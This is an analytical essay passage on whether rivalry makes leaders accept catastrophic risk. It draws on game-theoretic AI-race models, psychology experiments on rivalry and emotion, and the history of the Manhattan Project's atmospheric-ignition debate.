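Suppose q is 0.3, D is 1,000 and m is 0.6. For leaders who put the harm of defeat at 100, the simple formula gives a threshold of 3 per cent and the fuller formula gives 2.8 per cent. For leaders who put it at 10,000, the simple formula gives 300 per cent, which means they would accept certain disaster, while the fuller formula gives 43 per cent. Under the fuller formula, the threshold cannot rise above q/m, or 50 per cent, however much leaders fear defeat.

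That is still a very high limit, but fear is more useful for precautions that cost money but take no time. Cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth 10.6 to the less frightened leaders and 70 to the more frightened ones. The more frightened leaders should therefore be more willing to pay for better locks, as well as to skip a six-month test. Fear could lead a government both to hurry its programme and to improve its safety devices.

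### When danger can stop a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out how much shared danger it takes to stop a race. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

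The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. Which of these can last depends on the effective hazard, which is the danger of racing expressed as a constant rate of disaster.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race. If the danger is below this limit, both firms are better off racing. The upper limit is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. If the danger is above that limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

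With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, and with the discount rate in Fudenberg and Koh's example, two evenly matched firms would each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader gets only 0.340. Both firms want to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to pace in response.

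In Tan's model, by contrast, even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not stop either side from going ahead, because waiting does not reduce the danger if the rival will cause it anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether one side's caution reduces the shared danger. Gan's model of three AI companies falls between these two. One company's restraint leads the others to slow down only partly, and it achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

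In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, greater hostility can let pacing last at a lower level of danger. If the rival's progress does more harm, so that β rises from 1 to 1.5, and the hazard stays the same, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each firm's progress cancels more of what the other gains from racing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, more enmity meant less safety. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on what hostility changes, though. If it also makes a firm's own progress more valuable, so that α rises from 2 to 2.5, the lower limit returns to 0.5 and the upper limit rises to 1.25, so racing can survive greater danger.

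Even in this model, high danger does not always produce restraint. A leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up. Firms that can hide new models also have more reason to cheat, since they can build a lead before their rival responds. The firms in the model know how dangerous racing is, but real leaders may not. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

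### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

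Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this ranking because racing also increases several dangers for the racer, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. A country would then do better to wait if it expected its rival to wait (3 against 2), and to race if it expected its rival to race (2 against 0). They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible.

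Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Rendall and colleagues cite them on the danger of preventive war and the danger that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. Both dangers are greater if superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, and the belief that it would also makes the race seem worth winning.

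This argument can restrain only leaders who accept it. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to worry about losing control of it. These leaders could still want to beat China at building better AI. They would then fear the rival but not the shared danger, so the third view gives no reason to expect them to be more cautious.

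### Whether national threats crowd out common ones

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that this was the usual pattern. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the summary of his dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to protect humanity from threats to its existence. He studied the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. In his account, great powers can treat a technology as a danger to humanity or as a matter of national security. Their choice depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups and leaders' beliefs about threats. When they choose national security, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

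Matthew Rendall builds on Sears but puts more weight on other causes. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he argues that people disagreed at first about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had come to rely on the weapons and would have lost a lot by giving them up.

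Rendall also points out that it is easy to put off dealing with a small yearly risk. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, but to only about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Researchers in 1986 found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, and unemployment and inflation as immediate problems. If so, everyday concerns can draw attention away from a shared danger, just as a foreign enemy can.

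Defenders of the third view can reply that rivals have sometimes acted together against a common danger. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which largely agrees with Sears, lists ten cases that Sears examined and describes four as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The ozone hole is weak evidence, since protecting the ozone layer did not require anyone to give up a weapon. The limits on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons are more relevant, because the Cold War rivals agreed to them while still rivals.

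Sears also counted a response as a failure unless it was enough to ensure humanity's security, so even a treaty that removed half of a danger could fail. His question was whether states would give up or control a dangerous technology. A government that refuses to give up its nuclear weapons may still take great care to prevent them from exploding by accident.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points.

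| Point in dispute | A rival makes more risk worth taking | Organisations cause the risk | Shared danger restrains leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rival alone change choices? | Yes, people accept more risk | Hardly, if deadlines and rewards stay the same | Yes for private risks, much less for shared ones |
| Does the limit on total catastrophe move? | It rises, perhaps only slightly | People change their estimate of the risk, not the limit | It stays put, whatever the enemy does |
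| Did leaders know the risk? | Yes, and they chose to run it | Often not, because warnings seemed normal or never reached them | Yes, and they refused it or paid to reduce it |
| Does the rival or the deadline matter? | The rival, so risk-taking falls when the threat ends | Any deadline has the same effect | The rival, who also gives leaders a reason to pay for safety |
| Do rules change as well as conduct? | Yes, leaders loosen them on purpose | Conduct drifts while the rules stay the same | Rules against shared disasters hold or become stricter |

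The limit on the accepted risk of total catastrophe is the hardest of these to test. When the possible harm is enormous, the first view predicts that the limit will rise too little for historians to detect. A limit that seems fixed is therefore compatible with both the first and third views, though a clear rise would count against the third.

Rules are easier to study because someone has to decide to change them and usually writes down a reason. If officials loosened a rule after they began to fear a rival and before anyone broke it, they probably meant to accept more risk. If people had been breaking the rule for years, the officials may only have changed it to match what their organisation already did.

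## Does a rival by itself make people take more risk? The experiments

In an experiment, researchers can add a rival and keep everything else the same, which never happens in history. Ideally, they would give many people the same dangerous project, tell a random half that a hostile competitor was close behind, and count how many in each half skipped the safety tests. If everyone had the same deadline and rewards, any extra risk-taking would come from the rival. Most real experiments do only part of this.

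### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) came closest to imitating a technology race. It paired strangers online, each playing a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round whatever the opponent did: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

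A winner could suffer a setback at the end that wiped out their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Losers could not suffer a setback, and one player's setback did not hurt the other.

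These rules gave players a strong incentive to take a little risk. If the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and both players are always safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and, even under the 90 per cent maximum, has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so can expect about 99 points. But if both players are always unsafe under that maximum, each can expect only about 7 points.

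Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one. They also predicted that a person's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice among six coin-flip bets, would influence how often that person played Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their taste for risk did not predict how often they chose it.

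The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, who chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but about 69 per cent of the added group were South African, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

So the players responded only weakly to the size of the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that a self-interested player choosing among four simple strategies should open with an unsafe move when the maximum is 60 per cent and a safe one when it is 90. Overall, the players behaved much the same in both cases. This fits poorly with the view that people weigh an accident against defeat and go ahead if the odds are good enough, because such people should respond when the odds get worse.

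The players responded more to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 players and found that players were more likely to play Unsafe just after their opponent had. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The coefficient was about 0.6 in the two fullest versions, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to roughly 65 per cent. In the type of model they had planned, the effect was less than half as large, raising a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

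The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, as some race models predict for a capable laggard, is weaker than the title suggests. In the two fullest versions, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in rounds where both players had just been safe, but the effect was significant in only one. In the simpler versions, they were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character, because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents.

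Every player had a rival, so the game did not test how people would have behaved without one. The rival was an anonymous stranger who could take the prize but do no other harm, and no group faced a more threatening one. An opponent's unsafe move did bring the rival closer to winning, which is one of the two parts of perceived threat. But players may have copied the move out of spite, or because they took it as a sign of how people normally play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the link between the players' moves as cause and effect. Each player's risk was private, so the game also did not test whether people would hold back from risking a disaster that would ruin both sides.

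### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory gives psychologists a separate reason to expect frightened leaders to gamble. The theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. When they gave people hypothetical choices, 80 per cent preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. But 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble would lose them 3,200 on average.

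With those losses, the threshold formula, p* = qL / D, gives 75 per cent if waiting makes defeat certain (q = 1), defeat does 3,000 units of harm and an accident does 4,000. Leaders who followed the formula would therefore refuse an 80 per cent risk of an accident, but most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants accepted an 80 per cent risk of the larger loss. If leaders are like them, a rival who seems sure to win could make them accept a higher risk of an accident than the threat justifies.

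The prediction changes when the chance of a large loss is small. When people chose between a certain loss of 5 pounds and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 pounds, which are equal on average, 83 per cent chose the certain loss. The same preference leads people to buy insurance. A leader who faces likely defeat and a remote chance of catastrophe therefore has motives both to gamble and to play safe, and under the theory, the stronger motive depends on the exact numbers.

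Reference points are also hard to identify. Leaders who are two years ahead of a rival may count a shrinking lead as a loss, or may count any lead as a gain. A historian who already knows they took the risk can easily choose the reference point that explains it.

### Fear and anger

A leader can believe that a rival is dangerous without feeling afraid, and feeling afraid may have the opposite effect on risk-taking from the belief. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and bolder choices. The pattern appeared both in people who already felt these emotions and in people in whom the researchers had induced them. Their explanation was that anger gives people a sense of certainty and control, which fear takes away.

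After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and her colleagues were able to test this on people with strong feelings about a real enemy. They chose news clips that had triggered either fear or anger in pilot tests, as they explain in a passage reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008). Their paper, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, covers a national sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear made people give higher estimates of the risks they faced and plan more precautions, and anger had the opposite effects. Angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

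Angry people in this study thought the danger was smaller, so anger might lead someone to approve a hazardous programme without making them willing to accept more risk. But anger seems to affect choices as well as estimates of danger. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment in which angry participants took more risks than fearful ones in a gambling task.

The overall evidence for the theory is less clear. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experiments and found effects that only partly matched it. Those experiments tested emotions unrelated to the decision, such as anger about a film clip in someone who then has to choose a bet. A leader's anger at a rival is directly related to the decision, so its effect could well be larger.

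The best evidence that believing there is a threat is distinct from feeling afraid comes from a telephone survey. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, interviewed 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat mainly by how concerned people were about another attack on the country, and anxiety by how often people felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57, but about 86 per cent of people were concerned about another attack, while under a third had felt scared even sometimes.

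People who perceived high threat were 21 percentage points more likely than those who perceived low threat to support military action in Afghanistan even if it meant many American casualties, while people with high anxiety were 14 points less likely to support it than those with low anxiety. The anxiety questions covered feelings about the American response as well as the attacks, so people who disliked the war may have felt anxious because of it. Huddy and colleagues checked this by asking the same people about terrorists alone a year later, and more anxious people were still more likely to oppose war, this time in Iraq.

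Anxious people were also 17 percentage points less likely to answer at least three of four questions about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden correctly, although they watched slightly more television news. Frightened people may therefore prefer caution but misjudge which course is cautious.

Supporting a war differs from tolerating accidents in one's own programme, and a survey cannot prove that perceived threat caused the support. But if these findings carry over to leaders, those who calmly believe that a rival is dangerous, or who are angry about it, should accept more risk than those who are afraid. In that case, one of the most popular explanations, fear of falling behind, may be wrong about the emotion involved.

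*An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people, which found that anger was the main cause of the changes in attitude that follow terrorism and that these changes were fairly narrow. So a public that is angry at an enemy may want to punish it without wanting reactor tests cut short.

### Rivals who threaten nobody

Rivalry in sport carries almost no danger. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) studied nine seasons of American professional football. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which succeeds about 99 per cent of the time, or try a harder play for two points, which succeeds about 46 per cent of the time. The two-point play is riskier and earns slightly fewer points on average (0.91 against 0.99). After adjusting for the score, the time left and many other factors,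 the study found that teams tried it after 4.86 per cent of touchdowns against ordinary opponents and 6.67 per cent against famous rivals.

The second measure was how often teams gambled on keeping the ball on their fourth and last attempt to advance, instead of kicking it away. They did so 12.10 per cent of the time against ordinary opponents and 12.96 per cent against rivals. Both effects are small, and neither was statistically significant until To and colleagues adjusted for differences between teams and seasons. Matches between rivals may also differ from other matches in ways the analysis did not account for.

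Their laboratory experiment is more convincing because it changed little except the opponent's apparent university. Students at the University of Arizona played a card game against an actor working for the researchers. The actor wore the hat of either Arizona State University, the students' great rival, or the University of Colorado, which they cared much less about. Each round had 32 cards, and the students knew that 30 would earn 10 points each and two would wipe out the round's points. They could stop whenever they liked, and the higher scorer won an extra dollar.

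Over the four rounds that counted, the 137 students turned an average of 81 cards against the rival and 69 against the other opponent, or about 20 a round compared with 17. Both groups went well past 10 or 11 cards, the stopping point that gives the best average score on the odds they had heard. On those odds, the chance of having hit a losing card is 79 per cent by the 17th card and 87 per cent by the 20th. However, the researchers had rigged the rounds so that no losing card turned up until almost the end, which may have persuaded the students that the game was safer than it was.

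The prize, the cards and the time were the same in both groups, so this result counts against the idea that a rival hardly matters when deadlines and rewards stay fixed. It is also hard to explain with the threshold formula, because students who lost missed out on the same prize whether their opponent was a fan of Arizona State or Colorado. To and colleagues found that the students who faced the rival were more focused on success but no more concerned with avoiding losses. Their heart rates rose by about 8 beats a minute, compared with 3 in the other group.

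To and colleagues tested students under conditions likely to produce an effect. They invited only students with strong school spirit and a strong dislike of Arizona State, asked them to wear their own university's clothes, and had them spend five minutes writing about the relationship between the two universities. About 59 per cent of the students they screened qualified, so such feelings were common in that group, but people who felt lukewarm about the rivalry would presumably have reacted less.

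### Telling the public about a race with China

Researchers can test race framing directly by telling some people that their country is in a contest over AI and then asking everyone what rules they want. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some read a nationalist message about competition with China, and others read a warning about the dangers of an arms race. The nationalist message had little effect, but the warning reduced support for spending more on military AI. Because Zhang and Dafoe asked about military investment and cooperation with China, their experiment does not show whether race framing weakens support for safety rules. The survey also took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

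The more recent *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a better idea of the public's initial views. It asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to choose between varying packages of AI rules. On average, they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and international rules to national ones. People who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more, while political ideology made no difference.

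That is a general preference, and such preferences often weaken when people hear what they would have to give up. Someone who prefers safety to innovation in the abstract has not had to choose between safety and beating China. Still, if politicians loosen AI rules because of a rival, they will be moving away from the public's initial position and will have to persuade voters that the rival justifies the change.

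### From players to presidents

The people in these experiments had little in common with the head of a weapons programme. Players in the race game were about 28 on average, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland. They decided alone, within two minutes, and a setback cost them a few pounds. Officials usually have months to decide, with help from advisers and lawyers, and their mistakes can kill people.

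Officials may still think in much the same way as the public. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects measured in both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the gap between them. To and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced people with a lot at stake gamble to avoid losses. The football coaches they studied were highly paid professionals who planned many of their decisions in advance, and they still took slightly more risks against rivals.

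But the coaches' response was much weaker than the students'. That could be because expertise and preparation reduce the effect, or because the students were especially partisan and had just spent five minutes thinking about their rivals. If expertise and preparation are the reason, a government that decides slowly and in committee should be less vulnerable than a lone player at a screen, unless its members all share the same rivalry and encourage each other.

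The size of the risk is a bigger obstacle to applying these results than the choice of participants. In the race game the maximum chance of a setback was between 10 and 90 per cent, and in the card game a loss was more likely than not. The limits that American officials proposed for nuclear accidents ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. Kahneman and Tversky's participants gambled when the chance of a loss was 80 per cent and turned cautious when it was 1 in 1,000. A rival who makes people bolder in a card game could therefore affect someone quite differently when they are deciding whether to risk a very unlikely catastrophe.

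## Did fear of Germany move the limit on catastrophe? The first atomic bomb

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb thought for a time that there might be a tiny chance it would kill everyone on Earth. They also feared that Nazi Germany would build one first.

They belonged to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran its weapons laboratory, which opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes a letter in which he told the physicist Isidor Rabi that the Nazis left them no choice but to build the weapon.

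### Whether the bomb could burn the air

In a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe described how the worry began. In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley, California. Edward Teller was interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make heavy hydrogen nuclei fuse and release more energy. He asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If fusion in each patch of air could ignite the next, it would spread around the world.

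Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, he soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer on his return. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, a year later than Bethe did, and adds that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

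Fusion can spread through the air only if newly heated air gains more energy than it loses. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, but hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes through the transparent air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, LA-602. They assumed the worst case, that every close collision caused a reaction, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

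Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter, until at a little over 100 billion degrees the air lost only about 1.6 units of energy for each unit it gained. But a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium to heat a large enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, to that temperature. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Radiation leaving so large a ball would also hit hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

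On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

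The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. They finished LA-602 thirteen months later, so it cannot establish what the physicists knew when they set off the bomb. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it.

Other evidence suggests that most of them had stopped worrying. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at the test, and that he was afraid a part he had helped design would fail. The physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which his colleagues understood as a joke. But when the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, a senior science administrator, briefly thought it had. Teller wrote to Fermi that October that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists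 had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein notes that Teller had a motive to overstate the earlier doubt, since doing so made his assurances about the hydrogen bomb sound firmer.

### Compton's number

In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The best-known number in the story first appeared in the same article. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly less, so the project went on.

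Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in a million. Inside Science quotes Buck's own sentence, so she probably wrote three in a million, and Horgan's figure may be a slip.

Buck's two reports of Compton's view conflict. If Compton would rather have lived under the Nazis than run any chance of ending mankind, his acceptance threshold was zero, and a chance of slightly less than three in a million should have stopped him. In his own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton gave no number but wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations gave a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Nautilus found that many quotations in Buck's article repeat this memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

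Bethe rejected the three-in-a-million figure. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and so kept worrying after the others had stopped. The figure is also puzzling because LA-602 calculates a ratio of energy lost to energy gained. Converting a ratio of 1.6 into three chances in a million would require a further estimate of how wrong the physics might be, and no such estimate is known.

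Bethe was sometimes less certain. Time reported that he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Later work supports his stronger statement. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that the air could not sustain such a reaction. The oceans could do so only if they held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, and even then only a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite them. The physicists of 1942 had therefore worried about a danger that did not exist, but the risk they would have accepted still matters because leaders act on the risk they believe they face.

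### What such a limit would mean

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, then by the threshold formula, p* = qL / D, he would have counted extinction (D) as about 330,000 times as bad as the expected loss from holding back (qL). If the limit was one in three million, the ratio is 3 million.

The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time. If Compton counted only their deaths, a limit of three in a million implies that the expected loss from giving up the bomb was about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day. If giving up the bomb would have raised Germany's chance of victory by 30 percentage points, the limit implies that a Nazi victory was no worse than 23,000 deaths, which nobody on the project believed. Compton could have reached such a strict limit by counting all the generations who would never be born, but it seems more likely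 that nobody calculated the limit this way.

One reading is that the Nazi threat could not change the limit on extinction risk, which fits Compton's remark about slavery and the condition in his memoir. Another is that the threat raised the limit from zero to three in a million. Supporters of the second reading can argue that nobody would have run even that risk for a weapon they did not need. But they have to rely on the weakest evidence, a number that Buck published 14 years after the test.

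The third reading, that the number came from the retelling, has the most support. "One in a million" was a common way of calling a danger negligible, as the Hanford committee's use of it shows. Compton may have used a similar expression to tell a novelist that the physicists had ruled the danger out. In that case, the number is not evidence of how he weighed extinction against defeat.

A limit this strict would also have been hard to apply. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) argues that a tiny calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound, so the chance of a mistake can matter more than the result. Suppose physicists get an argument like this wrong once in 1,000 times, and that ignition has a 1 in 100 chance when they do. The total risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, even if the calculation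 puts the danger at zero. Someone who took the limit seriously would have wanted several independent checks, and experiments on nitrogen, before the test. LA-602 was still recommending such experiments in 1946.

It is also unclear whose limit it was. Compton was Oppenheimer's superior in 1942, but Army General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was responsible for the test in 1945. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that he found no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders about the danger. If he is right, those leaders never had the chance to weigh extinction against a German victory on the country's behalf.

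### When Germany dropped out

Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, but the Americans went on fearing a German bomb. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. If people had kept working because of that fear, they should then have slowed down or left.

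Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, left the project. In an interview at the National Security Archive, he recalled realising on arrival that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, because even the Americans, with enormous resources, were still far from building one. Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, describes a slower change of mind. In it, he said he grew unhappy over several months and decided to leave in October 1944, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised that anyone knew so early, but Rotblat was sure of the date.

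Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers forbade him to tell colleagues his reason, so he said he was worried about his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own later account, though "no less noble". Even Rotblat, the one scientist known to have left because he doubted that Germany was a rival, stayed for months after his doubts began.

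His colleagues' decision to stay that winter is weak evidence, because Sherwin believed that most of Los Alamos did not hear about the German failure until much later. Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945 is a better date to judge by, since everyone knew about it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, finds it remarkable that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, even though it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the staff never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender. He was defending his loyalty at a security hearing, so he had reason to stress his zeal, but the dates support his account. The test took place ten weeks after the surrender, and the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki within another four weeks.

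### Why the others stayed

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote in 1985, Rotblat gave several explanations for why other scientists stayed on the project. The one he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat was writing forty years later about a choice he had refused to make himself, but some of those who stayed described themselves in similar terms. The physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Bethe testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when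 the bomb dropped on Japan (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

General Groves's records are better evidence because he wrote them at the time. Byers quotes his note of a conversation with the undersecretary of war on 27 March 1945. They agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also told him that flinching from using the bomb would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Groves, who headed the programme, was separating the race from his other reasons, one of which was the embarrassment of having spent so much on nothing.

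A month later he listed his official reasons in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). He wrote that the bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

Japan was an enemy but not a competitor for the bomb, and it had been a likely target for years. In May 1943 the project's military policy committee favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Germany remained a possible target for a time. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves recalled that on 30 December 1944, during a German counter-offensive, President Roosevelt was willing to use the bomb against Germany. Germany could therefore still give the Americans a reason to hurry even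 after it stopped being a rival for the bomb.

Groves already saw the Soviet Union, then an ally, as the next rival, so for him the competition did not end when Germany was no longer a competitor. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), he said that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

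Some scientists did change their position as the threat faded. Leo Szilard had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the project, and The Spectator (1956) reports that he was ready to drop a bomb on Germany as a lesser evil than a Nazi victory. But he protested against dropping one on Japan. In June 1945 he and six colleagues in Chicago signed the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it in war. The signers objected to using the bomb on people without warning, but they did not ask for more safety work.

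The physicists went ahead with Trinity after Germany's defeat, but almost all of them thought the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, so even a very strict limit on risk would not have stopped them. Their decision to continue helps to explain what drove the programme, but we cannot infer from it what chance of extinction they would have accepted, with or without a German rival.

### Two deaths after the surrender

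Work at Los Alamos also risked accidents that everyone considered possible, including an unintended chain reaction in the laboratory. Plutonium gives off neutrons, which split other plutonium nuclei and release more neutrons. Most escape from a small core, but some materials reflect them back. With enough reflector around it, the core becomes critical, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself and can give everyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation. The scientists needed to know how close each core was to this point. During the war, they measured this by adding reflector by hand while watching a neutron counter.

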